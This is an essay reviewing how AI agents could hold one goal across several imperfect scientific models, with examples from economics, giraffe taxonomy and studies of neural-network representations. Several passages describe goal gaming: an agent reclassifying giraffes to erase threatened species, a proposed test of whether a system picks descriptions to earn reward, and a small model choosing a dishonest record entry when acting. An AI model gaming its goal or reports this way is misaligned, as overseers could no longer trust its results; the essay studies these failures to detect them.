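Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. In "weather-like" tasks, people make the same kind of forecast many times, so they can keep testing the model on new data. In "climate-like" tasks, they may get only one try and have to rely on expert judgement. In their example, climate models gave a 90 per cent range for the global temperature in 2100, but experts writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range.

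A similar judgement could easily change the choice between A and B. Suppose the scores are comparable, but experts give a one-third chance that neither model is adequate, and A leads by half a point on average in the other two-thirds of cases. If B is more than one point better on average when both models fail, B is the better choice overall. An agent should therefore give little weight to a small lead in an average of imperfect models.

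The best model available may also be too poor to use. Thompson and Smith have advised the START Network, a group of aid organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to protect people. Thompson and Smith expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no useful information, so they would advise basing those decisions on other things. Their own forecasting systems show a "purple light" when conditions are such that people should not interpret a model as usual. An AI agent could use a similar signal to avoid relying on a model outside its domain of validity.

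Economists have proposed a more formal rule for choosing when every model may be wrong. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci set it out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, a paper they first circulated in 2020. The agent starts with a set *Q* of models, each of which gives probabilities to the possible outcomes. It also considers other probability distributions, but takes them less seriously the further they are from the nearest model. In one version, the value of a plan *f* is

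*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of { *E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)] + λ · min over *q* in *Q* of *D*(*p*‖*q*) }.

Here *E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)] is the plan's expected utility under the distribution *p*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models. λ represents how much the agent trusts its models. If λ is very large, the agent considers only the models themselves and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility in any of them.

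Suppose the only model predicts a 90 per cent chance that a design scores 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it scores 0. The expected score is 9. With λ = 5 the design is worth 7.5, and with λ = 3 it is worth 6.1, because the agent then acts as if the chance of scoring 0 were about 76 per cent. If another design is certain to score 7, the agent will choose the risky design when λ is 5 and the safe one when λ is 3.

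This is a reasonable way to be cautious without always assuming the worst, but someone has to choose λ. The rule also needs one utility function that covers the outcomes in every model, so it can't supply a common unit. And if every model gives an outcome zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any distribution that allows it, so the agent ignores that outcome. This version of the rule therefore offers no protection against what Thompson and Smith call a "Big Surprise", an important event that the models cannot produce.

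### How the Bank of England used over fifty models

Central banks regularly make decisions with imperfect models. *Multi-Model Reasoning in Economics* (Jhun, 2023) describes how the Bank of England did so, drawing mainly on a 2013 account by the Bank's staff. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, was deliberately simple, with only fifteen observable variables and no banks. More than fifty other models covered what COMPASS left out, forecast additional variables or provided alternative forecasts.

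To study a shortage of credit, the economists began with a different model that, unlike COMPASS, included banks. They used it to project consumer spending after a shock to the banking system, then looked for a disturbance that would produce the same path in COMPASS. They chose the "domestic risk premium", which raises the cost of borrowing for households, and used software to calculate how large it had to be. COMPASS could then behave as if it had a financial sector.

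The economists did not have to average the two models' outputs, because they had transferred the relevant result into one model. The models also had an outcome in common, consumer spending. Jhun stresses that the economists had no set procedure for choosing the disturbance and had to use their judgement. They could check the forecast against those of other models, for instance against a weighted average of many statistical forecasts.

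One disadvantage is that COMPASS produced the right spending path through the wrong mechanism. It contains no banks, so if the government were considering a policy that acted directly on banks, the economists would need to return to the other model.

The Bank's goal of 2 per cent inflation also didn't depend on any of these models, because statisticians measure inflation by collecting prices. Two models might predict different inflation rates from the same interest rate, but anyone could check the published figure against the target. A committee voted on the interest rate, so the decision didn't have to wait for the models to agree.

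### One species of giraffe or four

Conservationists' goal of preventing extinctions is less settled, because biologists define "species" in several ways. The biological species concept groups populations that can interbreed. Phylogenetic concepts recognise smaller groups that share an ancestry and differ consistently from others. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues examined groups of organisms that biologists had classified in both ways, and found that phylogenetic concepts gave 48 per cent more species. In 2016, George Barrowclough and colleagues estimated that a similar switch in concept would raise the number of bird species from 9,159 to about 18,000. The average species would then have a smaller population, so more species could count as threatened even if the total number of birds stayed the same.

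The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. According to Muneza, Brown and colleagues in *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances*, the IUCN treated all giraffes as one species until 2025, based mainly on their coat patterns. In August 2025, its giraffe specialists recognised four species in *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, after reviewing newer evidence from genetics, anatomy and geography.

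Marneweck, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *State of Giraffe 2025*, estimated the population of each species and recommended a Red List category for it. Adding up their figures shows how the result would look for a single species:

| | 1995 | 2025 | Change | Recommended category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masai giraffe | 72,290 | 43,926 | −39% | Vulnerable |
| Northern giraffe | 23,771 | 7,037 | −70% | Endangered |
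| Reticulated giraffe | 36,000 | 20,901 | −42% | Endangered |
| Southern giraffe | 31,700 | 68,837 | +117% | Least Concern |
| All giraffes | 163,761 | 140,701 | −14% | |

Under one of the Red List's main criteria, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by more than 30 per cent over three generations, and Endangered if it has fallen by more than 50 per cent. If the 30-year changes are a fair guide, three of the four species are threatened under this criterion. A single giraffe species would not be, because the growth in southern giraffes offsets most of the losses elsewhere. (The recommendation for reticulated giraffes cites a fall of more than 50 per cent, but the estimates show only 42 per cent, which would make the species Vulnerable.)

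The result depends on more than the classification. The estimated total for all giraffes in 2015 was about 98,000, or 40 per cent below 1995. In December 2016, the IUCN moved giraffes, classified as a single species, from Least Concern to Vulnerable, as Henry reported in *IUCN Declares Giraffes Vulnerable to Extinction*. Some of the increase since then comes from better surveys. South Africa's estimate rose by 85 per cent in five years, and Marneweck and colleagues note that the recent figures for southern giraffes include more animals on private land.

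Suppose an AI system has to spend a conservation budget to prevent extinctions. If all 7,037 northern giraffes died, a species would be extinct under the new classification but not under the old one, because more than 133,000 other giraffes would remain. An agent that wanted to reduce the number of threatened giraffe species could also cut it from three to none by treating giraffes as one species again, so it would fail the test of no gain from switching.

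Better measurements can't fully settle this conflict. Genetic studies can show how much giraffe populations differ, but biologists still have to decide how much difference makes a species. Muneza and colleagues note that scientists have long debated how best to classify giraffes.

The IUCN settles the matter with a structured method called the Traffic Light System. According to the IUCN's summary, a task force used it to weigh the evidence, looking for several kinds that point to the same conclusion. The resulting classification is now the framework for assessing each species' risk of extinction. Michael Brown, one of the scientists involved, told Mongabay, in *Giraffe is now officially four species*, that the Red List assessment is "a separate, formal evaluation with its own expert review". The IUCN can revise the classification as new evidence appears.

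Separating these decisions makes it harder to choose a classification for the threat status it produces. The separation is incomplete because some of the same people take part in both. According to the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), its staff led the work behind the four-species classification, and some of them are now leading the Red List assessments as volunteers in the IUCN's specialist group. Those assessments, which determine how threatened each species is, were still under way in July 2026, nearly a year after the IUCN settled the number of species.

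Conservationists can still consider smaller groups in the meantime. The IUCN assessed some giraffe subspecies separately when it still recognised only one species. National Geographic's *Masai giraffes declared endangered* reported that Masai and reticulated giraffes were listed as Endangered, and Nubian and Kordofan giraffes as Critically Endangered, although giraffes as a whole were only Vulnerable.

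A goal could likewise refer to populations instead of species. Marneweck and colleagues divide giraffes into eight groups, the smallest of which is the West African giraffe, with 669 animals. If all eight survive, no giraffe species goes extinct under any classification that only combines these groups. This makes the goal more robust but more expensive, because money for the West African giraffe can't go to a larger group. Someone also has to decide where to stop dividing, since each group contains smaller ones.

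Counting animals in smaller groups also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Marneweck and colleagues recommend moving the Kordofan giraffe from Critically Endangered to Endangered because previous assessments had used the same South Sudanese figures for both Kordofan and Nubian giraffes. Correcting the double count did not change the risk to the animals.

To avoid double counting in their own database, Marneweck and colleagues use a fixed formula to choose between estimates of the same population:

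rank = 3 × quality + 2 × scale + age in years.

Lower numbers are better. Quality runs from 1 for the most reliable surveys to 5 for the least, and scale runs from 1 for a whole country to 4 for a single site. An eight-year-old ground survey of the highest quality at one site scores 3 + 8 + 8 = 19. A year-old aerial survey of the same site, with a quality of 2, scores 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, so the database uses the aerial survey. The weights are debatable, but the formula doesn't include how many giraffes each survey found, so nobody can use it to pick the more convenient number.

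Marneweck and colleagues also sorted the older population estimates into the new classification before calculating any trends. An agent should do the same whenever the definition of its goal changes. If it compared one giraffe species in 2016 with four in 2025, it could mistake the reclassification for a gain of three species.

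## Do current AI systems have one model of the world or several?

So far, the agent's models have been separate, named programs, such as a continuum model and an atomic one, so the agent could compare their outputs. A neural network consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers with no such labels. Training may leave it with one description of the world or with several partial ones for different tasks. Studies from 2024 to 2026 give evidence of both. Networks trained on different data increasingly represent the same things as similar, but a single network may give inconsistent answers about an object when someone describes it differently.

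### Pictures and captions

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns something researchers can measure in existing networks.

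Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision network are closest to it. They then find the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language network that receives only the captions. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. More capable language networks matched vision networks better, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that the most capable ones had the most similar representations.

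Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the world. Captions lose some of it, and more detailed captions did improve the match. A continuum model of silicon leaves out atoms, so the argument gives no reason to expect that model to share anything with an atomic model beyond the information both contain. The researchers also accept that systems built for a single purpose might not converge.

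*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected earlier measurements and showed that large networks can look alike even when they have nothing in common. Some of the representations contain eight times as many numbers as there are pictures, which makes accidental correlations more likely. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For a 24-layer network and a 32-layer network, that means 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance.

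To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a raw score *s* above τ becomes

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

and anything lower becomes zero. A raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if τ is 0.4. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction had little effect on the trend in shared neighbours, whose correlation with the language network's ability stayed near 0.85. For a measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so much of that apparent convergence came from the size of the networks.

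You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links and checked which links two networks had in common. More capable networks shared more of them. But when You and colleagues also required the networks to agree on the length of each link, most of the agreement disappeared:

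| Credit for a shared link whose length differs by 10% | Agreement that remains |
|---|---|
| 91% | 83% |
| 39% | 35% |
| Almost none | 5.5% |

The last figure sounds worse than it is. By a rough calculation, all three figures are about what one would get if the lengths typically differed by a little under 20 per cent. More importantly, greater ability improved agreement on lengths much less than agreement on links.

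Whether this matters depends on the goal. Suppose two networks each place three silicon parts on a line. Both put the intact part at 0 and the cracked one at 10, but the first puts a scratched part at 2 and the second puts it at 4. Each part has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the shortest links are the same. If the agent must reject any part within 7 units of the cracked one, it will accept the scratched part with the first network and reject it with the second.

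*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. Shuffling the captions controls for matches that arise by chance, but not for a bias in the data that both networks learned from.

### Fifty-nine networks for matter

The networks an agent would use for science also converge on similar representations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 networks that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some read the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others read a SMILES string, a line of text that spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds. The representations of these two groups were more alike than those of vision and language networks are. On familiar materials, the better a network predicted energies,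 the closer its representations were to those of the best network.

The distortions that Gröger and colleagues found should be small here, because the comparison used only the last hidden layer of each network and up to 50,000 structures from each dataset. One exception was MACE-OFF, a network that predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other accurate networks. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that what it learned will not transfer well to other molecules, and it did indeed perform worse than one competing network on a more varied test.

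Most of the networks that read atomic positions had trained on materials, so Edamadaka and colleagues also tested them on large molecules of a kind they had not seen. Nearly all performed badly, but their representations contained almost the same information, because they all missed features that matter in such molecules. On familiar materials, the weak networks' representations had differed from each other, so comparing them could have exposed the weak networks. An agent that trusted its networks whenever their representations matched might therefore get no warning that they were performing badly on unfamiliar molecules.

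The study also provides little evidence about conflicts between kinds of model, because all the networks that predict energies represent matter as atoms rather than as a continuum. Their convergence shows that different programs can learn similar versions of one ontology, which is useful, but it doesn't show that one goal can hold across several ontologies.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

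In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well must have learned the law behind its predictions. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict where each planet would be next in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

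They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. According to Newton, that force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's answers were poor even for our own solar system. To see what rule it was following, Vafa and colleagues took five samples of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers in each. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because the same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simpler program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

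The same study included a corridor of five cells, much like the one in de Blanc's example. Networks learned to read a list of moves and predict a legal next move, and their predictions were always legal. Vafa and colleagues then assigned a 0 or a 1 to each cell at random, trained each network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for any two lists of moves that end in the same cell. A score of 1 means the answers always matched, and 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative guess. The transformer scored 0.48, and the LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

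In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves, which is a clue to what they learn instead. Knowing the allowed moves is enough to play legally, but a goal such as "have more black pieces than white" can be met on one of those boards and not on the other. Any coarse-graining can lose distinctions that a goal depends on, but here nobody chose which ones to discard.

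Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa's network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then tested how well a simple linear formula could recover physical quantities from the network's internal numbers. In the table, 1 would be a perfect fit:

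| Past positions available | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network used forces, as Newton did. With a hundred, it worked more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and its predictions were more accurate. The same type of network, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore end up with either of two ontologies, depending on a setting unrelated to anyone's goal.

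Suppose an agent has to keep a spacecraft where the sun's pull is below some limit. Picking the network that predicts best would make the force harder to read. A fit of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32 per cent of the normal variation in the force, compared with 3 per cent for a fit of 0.999. The agent could avoid the problem by calculating the force from the predicted path, since the path gives the spacecraft's acceleration regardless of what the network represents internally.

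### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests a more general reason why good performance can hide a poor description of the world. According to its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, the usual training methods tend to fracture information that belongs together into disconnected pieces and to entangle those pieces, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

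A network that inspects silicon parts might, for instance, have one mechanism for recognising cracks in thick parts and another for cracks in thin ones. Correcting a mistake about thick parts could then leave the same mistake in place for thin ones. If crack and scratch detection were entangled, the correction might also change how the network classifies scratches.

Ordinary tests may not reveal this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can match on everything observed but predict different results when someone intervenes. Causal abstraction looks for this kind of difference. The orbit results fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because Vafa and colleagues studied how a network behaves when it learns a new task, and a network could behave inconsistently for other reasons, such as the unhelpful bins.

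### Do separate networks settle on the same physics?

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a small network, the "AI scientists" of the title, on problems from classical mechanics. Each copy started from different random values. For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, a copy learns a function that assigns a number to every combination of position and velocity. It then predicts acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 possible terms, built mostly from the function's rates of change. The function and the weights together are the copy's theory.

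Physics textbooks offer two theories of this form. One uses the Hamiltonian, or total energy, and the other uses the Lagrangian, which is normally kinetic energy minus potential energy. Both give the same motion. The copies mostly learned theories close to one or the other. As they had to explain more systems, they agreed more and moved from the Hamiltonian towards the Lagrangian. Even so, they sometimes formed distinct groups with different theories. A copy's random starting values strongly influenced which theory it learned.

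A single easy system hardly constrained the theory. For a weight on a spring, the correct rule is just that acceleration is proportional to displacement and in the opposite direction. One copy predicted the motion well but used 42 significant terms, many of them strongly correlated. The function it learned looked roughly like the energy but took negative values, which a spring's energy normally doesn't.

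Fu and colleagues chose the 172 terms so that the network could express both textbook theories. The convergence therefore holds only within that set, and a network given other terms might find a third theory. Ruetsche's objection to arguments from renormalisation applies here too.

Two theories can both be correct and still lead an agent to different conclusions about whether a goal is met. Suppose someone wants the energy of a spring to stay below 10 joules, and the spring has 6 joules of kinetic energy and 6 of potential energy. The Hamiltonian, their sum, is 12 joules, and the Lagrangian, their difference, is 0. An agent that took the function it had learned to be "the energy" would report failure if it had learned the Hamiltonian and success if it had learned the Lagrangian, although both theories predict the same motion.

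### One molecule, three identifiers

Language models can be tested more directly, because one can describe the same thing to them in different terms. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, did this with 896 approved drugs. They referred to each drug by its common name, its systematic chemical name or its SMILES string, and put the same questions to seven language models. These are the results for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised in chemistry:

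| Question | Correct with the common name | Correct with the SMILES string |
|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 38.8% | 2.1% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 76.7% | 94.6% |

All seven models showed the same reversal. For benzene rings, the SMILES string was better than the common name by 13 to 28 percentage points.

ChemDFM could write the correct common names of 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It gave the right use for 40 per cent of these drugs when asked by name, but for only 3 per cent when asked by string, so failure to recognise the molecule doesn't explain the difference. Adding the name to the string restored most of the missing knowledge.

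Saadi and Wang also gave models the string of one molecule with the name of another. ChemDFM identified the molecule by its name 86 per cent of the time, but its answers about benzene rings were right for the molecule in the string 95 per cent of the time. When asked directly whether a name and a string matched, the models rejected only 18 to 43 per cent of wrong names if the two molecules were similar.

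The study tests knowledge, not goals, but a goal can depend on that knowledge. An agent excluding heart drugs from a shipment might recognise some of them in a list of names and almost none in a list of SMILES strings. If the goal also excluded benzene rings, a mislabelled entry could lead the agent to apply the two conditions to different molecules. The agent would then fail the test of agreement without any conflict between scientific theories, since a name and a SMILES string refer to the same molecule.

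These models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and more capable systems may do better. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, correctly converted about 80 per cent of a set of SMILES strings into systematic names at its medium and high settings, and about 33 per cent at its low setting. Earlier models had managed almost none. A reasoning model could write down a drug's common name before answering, which would work like adding the name to the question. Saadi and Wang also improved all seven of their models by training them to answer from the string as they would from the name, which suggests that such gaps can be repaired once found.

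### The same dilemma in other words

Tests of moral judgement are closer to tests of a goal, since the answer is a verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents each dilemma in two versions with the same facts in the same order. In one version the language model makes a judgement about another person, and in the other it has to act in that person's place. For one dilemma, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the person should make an honest entry in a record, but it chose the dishonest entry in 20 of 32 runs when it had to make the entry itself.

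That is a large shift, but it comes from one dilemma and one small model, and the two versions differ in more than wording. People also sometimes fail to act on their own judgement, and this doesn't show that they have two descriptions of the situation. Still, the result suggests that asking an agent to rate outcomes is not enough to check its goal, because its plans may not follow the ratings.

Stable ratings can also be a bad sign. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small wording changes to 30 moral scenarios that altered their meaning. One scenario described a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the revised version changed the purchase to food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while that of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose slightly from 3.70 to 3.81. A test that measured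 only stability would have scored the language model higher than the humans.

Researchers therefore have to decide which changes ought to matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as removing a sentence of background or turning a sunny day into a rainy one. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds good consequences, vivid suffering or a family relationship. Many people would consider some of these additions good reasons to judge differently, so a different verdict in those cases wouldn't show that the system had misunderstood a redescription.

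### Testing verdicts across scientific models

None of these studies gives a system one goal and asks it to judge whether the same outcome, described in several scientific models, meets that goal. Simulated silicon parts would suit this test because a program could describe each part both as a list of atoms and bonds and as a map of stresses and surfaces. The goal might be that no crack is longer than 20 nanometres. Each description would need enough information to determine whether the part meets the goal, since otherwise the system's answers could differ because a description was incomplete.

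The researchers would need to measure how often the system gives the same verdict on two descriptions of one part, and how often it gives different verdicts on a part that meets the goal and one that doesn't. A system that always answered "met" would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. The researchers would also need to reword each description without changing the scientific model. If rewording changes 5 per cent of the verdicts and switching from a description of atoms to one of stresses changes 26 per cent, about 21 percentage points are due to the change of model.

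To find out why a verdict changed, the researchers could also ask for the length of the crack. Suppose the system reports 22 nanometres and "not met" from the list of atoms. If it reports 18 nanometres and "met" from the map of stresses, it has misread one of the descriptions. If it reports 22 nanometres and "met" from the map, it has read both the same way but applied the goal differently.

The system should also have to choose designs, since its choices may not match its ratings. To test for no gain from switching, the researchers could tell it that one description tends to give shorter lengths, then let it decide which description to use for parts with cracks close to 20 nanometres. They would compare how often it picks the description that gives shorter lengths when a "met" verdict earns a reward and when the verdict has no consequences. If it picks that description more often when there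 is a reward, it is choosing its description to get the reward.
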